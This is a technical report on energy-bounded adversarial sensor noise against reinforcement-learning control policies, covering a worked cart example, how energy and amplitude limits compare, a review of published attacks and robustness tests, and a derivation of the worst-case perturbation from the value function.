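# Adversarial Sensor Noise with Bounded Energy against Reinforcement-Learning Policies

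## How a learned controller depends on its sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its settings to collect a higher total score in future. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, driving and energy management among the uses of such policies.

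A policy gets all its information about the world from sensor readings, so anyone who can alter the readings can alter its behaviour. Adversarial sensor noise is a change to the readings chosen to do as much harm as possible. Its energy is the sum of the squared changes to the individual readings, and limiting that energy keeps the altered readings close to the true ones.

### A cart that must stop at a mark

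*Underactuated Robotics*, a course text from MIT, introduces control with a brick of unit mass that slides on a frictionless surface under a horizontal force. Here we put the same brick on wheels, and the task is to bring this cart to rest at a mark on the track.

The state of the cart is its position q, measured from the mark, and its velocity v. Together they determine how it will move under any given force. The observation is the sensors' measurement of the state, and it equals the state when the sensors are perfect. The action is the force u. Since the mass is one, the velocity changes at the rate u and the position at the rate v.

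The reward is a score that the designer chooses. A common choice for the cart is −(q² + v² + u²) per second, which penalises distance, speed and effort. The aim is to maximise the total reward over the whole run. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

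A policy, written π, maps each observation to an action. For this cart and this reward, without discounting, the best policy is exactly u = −q − √3·v. It pushes the cart towards the mark in proportion to the distance and brakes in proportion to the speed.

The value function V gives the expected total future reward from a state. Under the policy above, V = −(√3·q² + 2qv + √3·v²). A cart at rest one metre to the right of the mark has a value of −1.73. The value rises to −1.17 if the cart is rolling towards the mark at half a metre per second, and falls to −3.17 if it is rolling away at that speed. The gradient of V shows which small change of state would lower the value most, and an adversary can use this information too. For the cart at rest one metre out, an extra centimetre of distance lowers the value by about 0.035, and an extra centimetre per second of outward speed lowers it by 0.02.

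Few real machines allow formulas like these, so engineers train neural networks to stand in for the policy, the value function or both. Three training algorithms recur throughout the literature on sensor attacks:

- DQN (deep Q-network), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each action on a finite list, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.
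- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), adds a second network that outputs a continuous action, such as the force on the cart, and trains it towards actions that the first network rates highly.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly and removes the incentive to change them far in any one update.

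DDPG was developed to handle continuous actions. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that a DQN can't do this because it needs one output for every possible action, and a continuous force has infinitely many values.

### The attack as a loop

An attack on observations repeats four steps for as long as the controller runs:

1. The sensors measure the true state s.
2. The adversary adds a vector ξ, the observation perturbation, to the reading.
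3. The policy computes its action from the false reading s + ξ.
4. The true system moves from s under that action, and the reward depends on the true state.

Suppose the adversary adds a constant 10 centimetres to the cart's position reading. The policy then applies the force −(q + 0.1) − √3·v, which is zero when the cart stands still 10 centimetres to the left of the mark. The cart stays there until the run ends, losing 0.01 of reward every second, while the readings show it at rest exactly on the mark.

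The adversary has only misled the policy; it has not pushed the cart or changed its mass. Schott and colleagues conclude that a false reading affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision. A policy that reacts weakly to its inputs therefore gives the adversary little influence, though it may also control the machine badly. When the decision does change, the harm can build up because the next step starts from a worse state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this build-up over a run as the main difference from attacks on image classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

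Sensors can give false readings without a human attacker. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, begin with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice in the airspeed probes had corrupted the readings, and the pilots acted on them and put the aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover. Gupta and Yang allow nature to count as an adversary. This is a cautious way to design a controller, but ordinary faults are not chosen to do the most harm, so worst-case results overstate the danger from them.

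Their own experiment shows how small a harmful error can be. They took a trained controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and let an adversary alter one of its five readings, the sine of the pole's angle, by at most 0.016. This is twice the normal spread of that reading and equivalent to a tilt of about 0.9 degrees. The adversary achieved almost nothing for roughly 1,900 practice runs, then learned a pattern of errors that sharply reduced the controller's reward. The experiment used an amplitude bound, which caps the error on each sensor channel. Because the adversary attacked only one channel, this bound is the same as an energy limit of ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 0.016 at each moment, where ‖ξ‖₂ is the square root of the energy. The total energy over a full run of 1,000 steps could not exceed 0.25.

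### Disturbances of other kinds

Much of the work on robust control concerns disturbances that enter elsewhere. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, distinguish four entry points, each standing for a different way in which a real machine departs from its simulation. Applied to the cart, they look like this:

| What the adversary disturbs | Motion of the cart | Typical physical cause |
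|---|---|---|
| State | position changes at v + ξ₁, velocity at u + ξ₂ | forces missing from the model, such as wind |
| Action | velocity changes at u + ξ | a motor that delivers the wrong force |
| Model parameter | velocity changes at u / (1 + ξ) | a cart heavier or lighter than assumed |
| Observation | velocity changes at π(q + ξ₁, v + ξ₂) | a faulty or falsified sensor |

The last row follows the attack loop above. Lutter and colleagues instead add ξ to the state inside the equations of motion, leave the policy's input unchanged, and describe the two formulations as identical. They differ for the cart, because neither its drift nor its response to force depends on its position. A false position therefore has no effect in their version, but shifts the cart's resting place by 10 centimetres in the attack loop. The two versions agree (up to the sign of ξ) only if the error is constant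 and one tracks the sensor readings rather than the cart itself. This difference matters to anyone who uses their result, because their derivation uses an explicit energy limit.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance is thus weak evidence of robustness to another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In a robust Markov decision process, the usual model for uncertain masses and lengths, the controller reads the true state, but the environment's response to its actions can change. In a two-player game, both players see the true state, and the opponent can change it. An attack on observations changes what the controller reads, without directly changing the true state or how the environment responds.

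Random noise alters sensor readings, but it is not chosen to mislead the controller. The standard model of a controller with imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns fixed probabilities to the possible readings. Zhang and colleagues point out that fixed probabilities cannot represent an adversary who picks the worst reading each time.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared random noise with deliberate attacks on a policy trained to play the video game Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected its play. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that most disturbs the network's output, succeeded at far lower levels, and the settings they used included ε = 0.001. These limits are on amplitude, but they can be converted to energy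 because the image had 42 × 42 pixels. At ε = 0.001, the FGSM perturbation had an energy of at most about 0.0018 per frame. The nearly harmless random noise averaged about 0.24, more than 130 times as much, so an energy limit is a poor guide to harm unless one also knows whether the direction is random or chosen by an attacker.

Poisoning is a separate problem because it happens while the policy is still learning. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, proposed altering the frames that reach a DQN during training so that it learns a policy the attacker chose. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, also lists falsified rewards among the weaknesses of training. This report concerns attacks at test time, when the policy no longer changes.

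### What the adversary may know

In most of the literature, the adversary can see the true state. How much it knows about the policy varies more, and the strength of the attack depends on that knowledge.

An adversary that has the policy's weights (white-box access) can compute how each reading influences the action and choose the perturbation accordingly. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while methods that refine the perturbation repeatedly need tens or hundreds. The number of passes matters because the false reading has to arrive before the controller's next decision.

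An adversary can use the value function to estimate which situations are worth disrupting, which the policy's weights do not provide. Kos and Song altered frames only when the estimated value was above a threshold, which in Pong means that the player is close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per game and was very effective, whereas altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game, was not. However, an adversary does not always have a usable value function, and Zhang and colleagues found that the one learned during training can be a poor guide. Two of their attacks do not use it.

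With black-box access the adversary can only watch the policy or query it. One option is to estimate the effect of each change by trial, which Schott and colleagues put at hundreds to thousands of queries per reading. Another is to train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning, as Gupta and Yang did; most of the work then happens before the attack. A third is to train a substitute for the same task, attack that, and hope the perturbation also works on the target. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested such transfers on Atari games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Perturbations computed on a substitute did less damage than those computed on the target, and less still when a different algorithm had trained the substitute. In most games they still lowered the score considerably, so keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection.

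### Early history, 2017 to 2020

Attacks on policies grew out of work on image classifiers. By 2014 researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Policies that play video games from the screen also take pictures as input, and they became the first targets. In January 2017 Behzadan and Munir published work that focused mainly on attacks during training. Huang and colleagues followed in February with attacks on already trained policies.

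Huang and colleagues attacked every frame of four Atari games, using policies trained with three algorithms, including DQN. With an amplitude bound of ε = 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the score often fell by half or more. They also ran an early test of noise with bounded energy. They set the limit at the energy of a perturbation that changes all 28,224 input numbers by ε, which gives ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 0.168 for ε = 0.001. Every perturbation within the amplitude bound also satisfies this energy limit, so an optimal adversary could do at least as much harm under the energy limit as under the amplitude bound.

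In March 2017, Lin, Hong and colleagues objected in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacking every frame is wasteful and easy to detect. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move does no harm. Their adversary waited until the policy strongly preferred one action over another, then searched for a small change that would produce the least preferred one. Across five games, this did as much damage as constant attack with a quarter as many interventions. The attack was formally limited by a cap on the number of altered steps, an early form of the budgets that cover a whole run. A second tactic steered the player to a state chosen in advance and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

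Most of these attacks pushed the policy away from its preferred action at the moment of attack, but a wrong action now does not always lead to the lowest total reward. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) later illustrated this flaw with a small grid world. In the grid, the paths to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction, so an adversary that changes the action there steers the policy away from the worst outcome.

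In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced what became the field's common model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the adversary tries to minimize total reward over the whole run. They developed a defence within this model and tested it with PPO, DDPG and DQN in ten environments. The loop has stayed the same since. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the policy still acts on the altered observation, while the true state determines the motion and the reward. The model requires only that each false reading come from a perturbation set around the true state, and the set can have any shape. The 2026 work uses a box, which bounds each channel separately, whereas an energy limit makes the set a ball.

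## What an energy limit allows the adversary to do

An energy limit can apply to each time step or to a whole run. A limit on the whole run lets the adversary save its energy for one large sensor error.

### Limits per moment and per run

The instantaneous energy bound requires ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α at every step. The episode energy budget caps the sum of ‖ξ‖₂² over all steps at E and lets the adversary divide that total among the steps in any way. An average-power limit caps the mean energy per step at P. For a run of known length T, this is the same as an episode budget of E = PT.

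The literature uses "energy" loosely. Lutter and colleagues call ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α a bound on signal energy, but α limits the norm. The energy limit is α², since their proof writes the constraint as ξᵀξ ≤ α². A reader who took α = 0.1 to mean an energy of 0.1 would allow a norm of 0.316 and ten times the intended energy of 0.01. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) limits the square root of the total energy over a whole run to τ, so the energy limit is E = τ².

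An adversary that holds ‖ξ‖₂ at 0.1 for 1,000 steps uses a total energy of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. If its only limit is a total energy of E = 10, it can also do nothing for 999 steps and then add a perturbation of norm √10, or about 3.16. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) makes the same conversion with norms, turning a limit of ε per step over H steps into a whole-run norm of B = ε√H.

| Limit | Formula | Value for a steady norm of 0.1 over 1,000 steps | Largest single perturbation it allows |
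|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous bound | ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α | α = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episode budget | Σ‖ξ‖₂² ≤ E | E = 10 | 3.16 |
| Average power | (1/T) Σ‖ξ‖₂² ≤ P | P = 0.01 | 3.16 |

Every attack that stays within α = 0.1 also fits within E = 10, but many attacks that fit within E = 10 exceed α = 0.1.

Some authors integrate the energy over time instead of summing it over steps. If the controller acts 100 times a second, 1,000 steps last 10 seconds, and a sum of 10 corresponds to an integral of 0.1. For a constant error over a fixed duration, doubling the sampling rate doubles the sum but leaves the integral unchanged, so a budget stated as a sum is hard to interpret without the sampling rate.

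Whether the adversary benefits from saving its energy for a short burst depends on the system. For the cart with its best policy, a false reading causes an error in the force, and the reward lost equals the integral of the squared force error over time. A position error of 10 centimetres lasting 10 seconds therefore reduces the reward by 0.1, about the same as an error of 3.16 metres lasting a hundredth of a second.

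In other tasks, some moments are more dangerous than the rest, and an adversary with an energy budget for the whole episode can save its energy for them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the controller can recover even from a reading that has lost nearly all its information, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible.

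An adversary that receives energy at a steady rate can also save it for one large perturbation. In *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming* (2023), an attacker who jams links in a network may spend at most κ + ρk by step k, where κ is an initial reserve and ρ a constant supply. The paper counts jammed links instead of squared noise, but the same limit can apply to both. With κ = ρ = 0.01, an adversary that waits until the thousandth step has saved an energy of 10, enough for the same perturbation of norm 3.16.

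Limiting both instantaneous power and total energy rules out such bursts. *Robust Distributed Averaging in Networks* (2013) sets both limits for an adversary who corrupts measurements. It assumes that the adversary has enough energy to use full power throughout, and finds that the adversary should then use full power whenever it has any influence. With less energy, the adversary must choose when to attack. For example, E = 1 and α = 0.1 allow full strength in only 100 of 1,000 steps.

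The instantaneous bound fits directly into the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues, where the perturbation set depends only on the current state. A limit on total energy over an episode fits only if the remaining energy is added to the state, because what the adversary may do now depends on how much energy it has already used.

### The ball and the box

Most published tests use an amplitude bound, which limits each sensor's error to ε. With two sensors, the allowed errors form a square of half-width ε. An energy limit with α = ε allows a disc that touches the sides of the square but misses its corners, which are ε√2 from the centre. With n sensors, the corners are ε√n from the centre, because each of the n squared errors there equals ε². So the ball of radius ε lies inside the box of half-width ε, and the box lies inside the ball of radius ε√n.

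The gap between the two balls grows with the number of sensors. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with these limits:

| Task | Readings n | Amplitude bound ε | Radius of the ball around the box, ε√n | Largest energy per step, nε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.075 | 0.249 | 0.062 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 0.05 | 0.206 | 0.043 |
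| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 | 2.1 |

Hopper and Humanoid have the same ε, but the Humanoid adversary may use 34 times as much energy per step.

In the Hopper test, the strongest attack in the box cut the average reward of an ordinary PPO policy from 3,168 to 734. An adversary under an energy limit with α = 0.249 can use the same attack, so it can do at least that much harm. It can also put its whole allowance into one sensor, which gives an error more than three times as large as any single-sensor error in the test.

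When α = 0.075, the adversary's ball lies inside the box, so its worst case can be no worse than the box's true worst case. In eleven dimensions the ball fills less than 0.1% of the box's volume, but the 734 figure doesn't show how much of the damage required noise in the box's corners. For α between 0.075 and 0.249, neither set contains the other, so the box test doesn't settle how bad the ball's worst case can be. Surviving the attacks in a box test is weaker evidence than knowing the box's true worst case, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody tried.

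The same mismatch can occur within one paper. Sun and colleagues prove guarantees under a limit on the ℓ2 norm ‖ξ‖₂, but test their PPO policies with attacks under an amplitude bound of 0.075. On Hopper, such an attack can reach a norm of 7.9 over a 1,000-step run, or E = 62. A guarantee for a much smaller B doesn't cover the attacks in the test.

### Why energy suits sensor noise

Engineers usually model sensor noise as Gaussian. If each of n channels has independent noise with variance σ², each squared error averages σ² and the mean energy is nσ². For σ = 0.075 on Hopper's 11 readings, this is 0.062 per step, equivalent to a norm of 0.249.

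The probability of such noise depends only on its energy, so a ball contains the most plausible errors. A box fits the noise less well, since one of half-width σ contains all 11 errors only 1.5% of the time. Widening it to 3σ raises this to 97% but puts the corners at 9.9σ, whereas a ball that contains 97% of the noise needs a radius of only 4.6σ. The wider box therefore allows the adversary large errors on every channel at once, which the real noise would almost never produce.

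Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any hard limit excludes some of it. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to norm limits in general in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, and instead penalise the adversary for departing from an assumed noise distribution. A ball is still a reasonable summary of the noise if one states how much of it the ball contains.

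Research on the security of control systems gives two further reasons for limiting energy. *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Injection Attacks on Actuators* (2023) assumes that total energy is finite because a real attacker stops at some point. It also counts the attack as undetected while the energy of the detector's signal stays below a threshold, so energy measures both the attack and its visibility. *Risk assessment and optimal allocation of security measures* (2022) also assumes finite energy and compares this assumption to H∞ control, a theory of how much disturbances of finite energy can affect a system. Both reasons support an episode budget more than a limit at each moment.

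### Random noise of the same energy

Testing a policy with random noise at the adversary's energy limit understates the danger, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

For small errors, the immediate harm is proportional to the noise's component along the most harmful direction. An adversary can put all of its noise in that direction, while random noise is spread across all n dimensions. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and each averages 1/n because no direction is special. Its component along the most harmful direction therefore has a root-mean-square size of 1/√n. To push as hard in that direction as adversarial noise, random noise needs √n times the norm, or n times the energy, and it still pushes in the helpful direction half the time.

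1/√n is 0.30 for Hopper, 0.05 for Humanoid and 0.024 for the 42 × 42 images of Pong. Random noise in Pong would therefore need about 1,764 times the attack's energy to match its effect. This fits the earlier Pong result, in which random noise with over 130 times the attack's energy had almost no effect.

A similar calculation exists for classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended this to an adversary confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, which needs about √(d/m) times as much noise as an unrestricted adversary. With control over 1% of the dimensions, it needs about 10 times as much, however many inputs there are. For sensors, this suggests that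 partial access can be nearly as dangerous as full access, although a real attacker controls particular channels rather than a random subspace.

Experiments with policies agree. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, attacked PPO policies inside boxes of several sizes, both with uniform random noise and with three deliberate attacks. Uniform noise in a box has a mean energy of nε²/3. Random noise at ε = 0.20 therefore averages 0.0133 per channel, while no attack at ε = 0.10 can exceed 0.01. The random noise has at least a third more energy and still does much less harm:

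| Task | Discounted reward without attack | Loss from random noise, ε = 0.20 | Loss from the strongest attack, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 269.2 | 5.5 | 162.3 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 421.5 | 99.7 | 253.5 |
| Walker2d | 278.5 | 11.4 | 139.0 |

The ratio of the losses varies from about 2.5 to 30, so 1/√n alone does not predict the lost reward. This expression describes the push at one moment, and the loss also depends on whether the robot recovers before the next push.

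### Units and weights

Energy adds up squared errors, but metres and metres per second have no common unit. Adding their squares implies a choice of weights. For the cart, the force error has the size |ξ₁ + √3·ξ₂|, with ξ₁ in metres and ξ₂ in metres per second. The table shows the worst attack under ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 0.1 when only the units change:

| Unit of position | Unit of velocity | Worst perturbation | Reward lost per second |
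|---|---|---|---|
| m | m/s | 0.05 m and 0.087 m/s | 0.04 |
| m | cm/s | 0.1 m, almost no velocity error | 0.01 |
| cm | m/s | 0.1 m/s, almost no position error | 0.03 |

The cart, the policy and the number 0.1 are the same in each row. A change of units alters both the harm, by a factor of four, and which sensor looks vulnerable.

The remedy is to state the weights explicitly, as in Σ(ξᵢ/cᵢ)² ≤ α², where cᵢ is a typical error of sensor i in its own unit. The set of allowed noise vectors then changes from a ball to an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of the less accurate sensors. If cᵢ is the standard deviation of the sensor's noise, equally likely errors again have equal energy.

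Researchers usually choose other weights. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings, which divide each channel by its standard deviation. With ε = 0.075, the adversary can then change a velocity reading with a standard deviation of 2 m/s by up to 0.15 m/s. Normalising makes the channels comparable in size, but a quantity that varies a lot may have a very accurate sensor. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its limit to the raw readings and notes that its budgets are therefore specific to each environment. The same ε permits different physical errors in these two works.

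Even with sensible units, sensors differ greatly in how much harm the same energy can do. Chen and colleagues added a constant offset to one Hopper reading at a time and averaged the reward over 20 runs. Without an offset, the policy earned 3,548. An offset of 0.4 on the torso's angle left the reward at 3,584, but the same offset on the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. Both offsets have a norm of 0.4 and an energy of 0.16 per step. Which sensor is most vulnerable also depends on the size of the offset. At 0.2, the height reading was the most harmful channel, and the reward fell to 2,169. Constant offsets are weak attacks, so these numbers compare the sensors but don't give the worst case for any of them.

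### Limits fitted to the policy

Chen and colleagues give each channel its own limit and recompute the limits at each step. They call the result a Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set (PD-NUUS). The set is a box with unequal sides, in which reading i may be wrong by at most rᵢ(s) in state s. The user chooses a tolerance β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted reward. The method then searches for the widest box, measured by the sum of the rᵢ averaged over the states the policy visits, for which the worst attack reduces discounted reward by at most β.

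Solving this exactly is impractical, because an attacked policy visits different states from an unattacked one. The method uses the unattacked states instead and adds a penalty for attacks that change the policy's action probabilities. It then approximates the effect of small errors by a quadratic function. As long as no limit reaches its allowed minimum or maximum, this gives a formula:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

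Here gᵢ measures how quickly an error in reading i changes the expected quality of the action. Mᵢ is a cautious estimate of the curvature, which is large where the policy reacts strongly. The constant κ, which the method estimates from runs without an attack, is the same for all states and grows with β. The limits are therefore narrow for sensitive readings and wide for those the policy hardly uses.

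The experiments covered Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with ordinary PPO and three versions trained for robustness. In a fixed box of ε = 0.10 on HalfCheetah, the largest loss ranged from 1.4 for one robust version to 253.5 for ordinary PPO. With PD-NUUS at β = 20, the range was 4.2 to 19.9. The largest loss stayed within β in 77% of the 48 combinations of task, policy and tolerance, and within 1.25β in 85%. But at β = 40, one robust policy lost 127.7 on Hopper and another lost 128.3 on Walker2d, both more than three times β.

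The tolerance depends heavily on the weight of the penalty, which the researchers set by hand for each task and policy. For one Hopper policy at β = 40, a weight of 0.15 led to a loss of 189.0 and a weight of 0.2 to a loss of 21.7. With no penalty, losses at β = 20 ranged from 55 to 285. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but the limit is far too loose to be useful. At their discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.15, it is about 3.3 million times the square of the largest advantage (the gain from one action over the policy's average).

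Discounting also hides much of the harm, because later rewards count for less. In the Hopper test at β = 20, the strongest kind of attack reduced one robust policy's discounted reward of 256.4 by 7.2, or about 3%. The same attack reduced its undiscounted reward from 3,203 to 1,803, or by 44%. A tolerance that looks strict can therefore permit failures later in the run, and the researchers suggest using average reward instead.

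The box that PD-NUUS produces reflects the policy more than the sensor. It is smaller for a fragile policy than for a robust one, so both may lose about the same amount. The useful result is the box's size, which an engineer can compare with each sensor's known errors. That size can't be converted into a single energy limit, because the box changes from state to state. The experiments capped each rᵢ at 2.5, which on Hopper guarantees only that the noise's norm stays below 8.3 at any step.

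## Deriving the worst perturbation at one moment

The adversary can add any perturbation ξ to the sensor reading that satisfies the energy limit ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α. Lutter and colleagues derived a formula that gives the most harmful perturbation directly from the gradient of the value function. However, their equations of motion do not quite describe a false sensor reading, and modeling the sensor directly gives a different answer. Under the direct model, the harm at one moment is proportional to α² instead of α if the policy is smooth and exactly optimal.

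### The controller and the adversary as players

Lutter and colleagues consider machines that move according to

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u

Here x is the state and ẋ is its rate of change. The drift a(x) is the motion without any action, and the control matrix B(x) gives the effect of the action u. The drift can be nonlinear, but the action must enter linearly. Doya (2000) points out in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space* that most mechanical systems satisfy this condition, because acceleration is proportional to force. For the cart, x = (q, v), the drift is (v, 0) and B is the column (0, 1).

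The reward must have the form r = h(x) − g(u), where h depends on the state and g is a penalty on the action. The penalty must be strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, so that there is only one best action. For the cart, h = −(q² + v²) and g = u². A reward at time t is discounted by exp(−ρt), the continuous-time version of γᵗ.

The controller now chooses u to maximise the total reward, and the adversary chooses ξ to minimise it. The value function of this game satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) equation:

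ρV(x) = max over u, min over ξ of [ h(x) − g(u) + ẋᵀ∇V(x) ]

The bracket contains the reward earned now and the rate at which the state's value changes. Without the adversary, the equation reduces to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which Doya used to derive learning algorithms. Both players follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state. Since the motion is deterministic, the worst perturbation is deterministic too.

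To represent a sensor error, Lutter and colleagues shift the state inside the equations of motion:

ẋ = a(x + ξ) + B(x + ξ)u

Their first paper derives the optimisation problem by expanding the value one time step ahead and letting the step shrink to zero. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021), a longer version, starts from the HJI equation. The remaining steps are the same in both.

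### Solving for the perturbation

The controller's part is short. If B does not depend on ξ, the terms containing u are uᵀBᵀ∇V − g(u), and setting their derivative to zero gives

B(x)ᵀ∇V = ∇g(u)

Because g is strictly convex, exactly one u solves this equation. Without an adversary, the cart has ∂V/∂v = −2q − 2√3·v and ∇g = 2u, so u = −q − √3·v, which is the policy from the first section.

The adversary's part takes six steps:

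1. Only the motion depends on ξ, so the adversary minimises ∇Vᵀ(a(x + ξ) + B(x + ξ)u) subject to ξᵀξ ≤ α².
2. For small ξ this expression equals a constant plus zᵀξ, where z = (∂a/∂x + (∂B/∂x)u)ᵀ∇V. Each entry of z measures how strongly an error in that channel affects the value.
3. The Lagrangian combines the goal with the limit: zᵀξ + (λ/2)(ξᵀξ − α²). The multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on energy.
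4. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard tests for an optimum under a constraint. The first is that the derivative with respect to ξ vanishes: z + λξ = 0, so ξ = −z/λ.
5. The perturbation must respect the limit, which requires λ ≥ ‖z‖₂/α.
6. Either λ is zero or the perturbation uses its full allowance. A λ of zero would require z = 0, so in every other case λ = ‖z‖₂/α.

Substituting this λ gives the published formula:

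ξ = −α z/‖z‖₂

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms this result, since zᵀξ cannot fall below −α‖z‖₂ anywhere in the ball and this ξ reaches that value. The adversary therefore uses a perturbation of the maximum norm α unless z = 0, in which case the formula is undefined and every direction is equally good to first order. The harm per second is α‖z‖₂, so doubling α doubles it.

Step 2 makes an unstated approximation. It evaluates the derivatives of a and B at x, but the exact condition needs them at x + ξ, which is not yet known. The derivatives are the same at both points when the drift is linear and B is constant, as for the cart. A pendulum's drift contains the sine of its angle, whose derivative is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, so the formula predicts that an angle error there has no effect through gravity. A 0.1-radian error actually reduces the gravity term by only 0.5%, but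 a 1-radian error reduces it by 46%.

### The solution under an amplitude bound

With a limit of ε on each channel, the adversary can treat the channels separately. It pushes each one as far as possible in the harmful direction:

ξᵢ = −ε sign(zᵢ)

The amplitude-bounded adversary does harm at a rate of ε times the sum of the |zᵢ|. Suppose z = (10, 1) and both adversaries' limits are 0.1. The energy-bounded adversary puts 99% of its energy into the first channel and does harm at a rate of 1.005. The amplitude-bounded adversary moves both channels by the full 0.1 and reaches 1.1, using twice the energy for 9% more harm. Its advantage is largest when all n entries of z have the same size, in which case it does √n times as much harm as the energy-bounded adversary.

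If no entry of z is zero, the sign formula gives a corner of the box, and the perturbation jumps to another corner when one entry changes sign. The perturbation from the energy formula turns smoothly as z turns, except where z passes through zero.

Lutter and colleagues bound the energy of sensor errors, which suits Gaussian noise. They bound the amplitude of errors in masses and lengths, because a common assumption is that each parameter may be off by up to 15%. If the permitted range is not symmetric about zero, the formula adds the range's midpoint to the perturbation and replaces ε with half the range's width.

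### Treating the control matrix as fixed

If the perturbation changes B, the controller's best action should depend on the perturbation. The exact condition is B(x + ξ)ᵀ∇V = ∇g(u), where ξ depends on u. This equation has no general closed-form solution, so Lutter and colleagues assume B(x + ξ) ≈ B(x).

This assumes that the motor has nearly the same effect everywhere within a distance α of the true state. The cart alone meets this condition exactly. If it carries a pole with a weight at the tip as heavy as the cart, the same force accelerates the cart less when the pole leans. An error of 0.1 radians in the pole's angle then changes the relevant entry of B by about 1% near upright and 6% near 45 degrees.

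They give two reasons for the approximation. An adversary that could greatly change the dynamics at every step would make the controller's task impossible. The approximation also means neither player can react to the other's choice, which they describe as a common assumption in earlier work.

A better reason applies only when α is small. Ignoring the change in B shifts the chosen action by an amount proportional to α. Since the action is at a maximum, this shift changes the bracket only in proportion to α², while the adversary's own effect is proportional to α. So it is reasonable to drop the change in B from the policy and keep ∂B/∂x in z, although the two choices look inconsistent.

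### Does shifting the state falsify the reading?

This shift and a false reading differ for the cart, as the first section showed, although Lutter and colleagues call them identical. Writing out the motion of the true state shows where the difference comes from.

In their equation the physics acts at x + ξ while the policy reads x. Call the first of these y, so that y is the true state and x = y − ξ is the reading. Differentiating y gives

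ẏ = a(y) + B(y)π(y − ξ) + ξ̇

where ξ̇ is the rate at which the perturbation changes. A false reading should instead enter only through the policy. This is the usual model in control theory: Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, writes the motion under a measurement error e as ẋ = f(x, k(x + e)), where k is the feedback rule. For the machines considered here it becomes

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)π(x + ξ)

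*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses the same structure for reinforcement learning. It writes the value as V(s, s̃), where s is the true state and s̃ is the state the policy reads. The worst reading is the permitted s̃ with the lowest value.

When the error is constant, ξ̇ is zero, so the two equations of motion agree up to the sign of ξ, but the rewards still differ. The shifted model computes the reward from x, which is now the sensor reading, so a cart 10 centimetres from the mark loses nothing if its sensor shows zero. In the attack loop of the first section, the same cart loses 0.01 per second.

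When the error varies, the extra term ξ̇ moves the machine independently of the motor. Suppose the cart's velocity error swings between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s once a second. Its rate of change reaches 0.63 m/s², compared with the 1 m/s² that the motor produces when the cart is at rest one metre from the mark.

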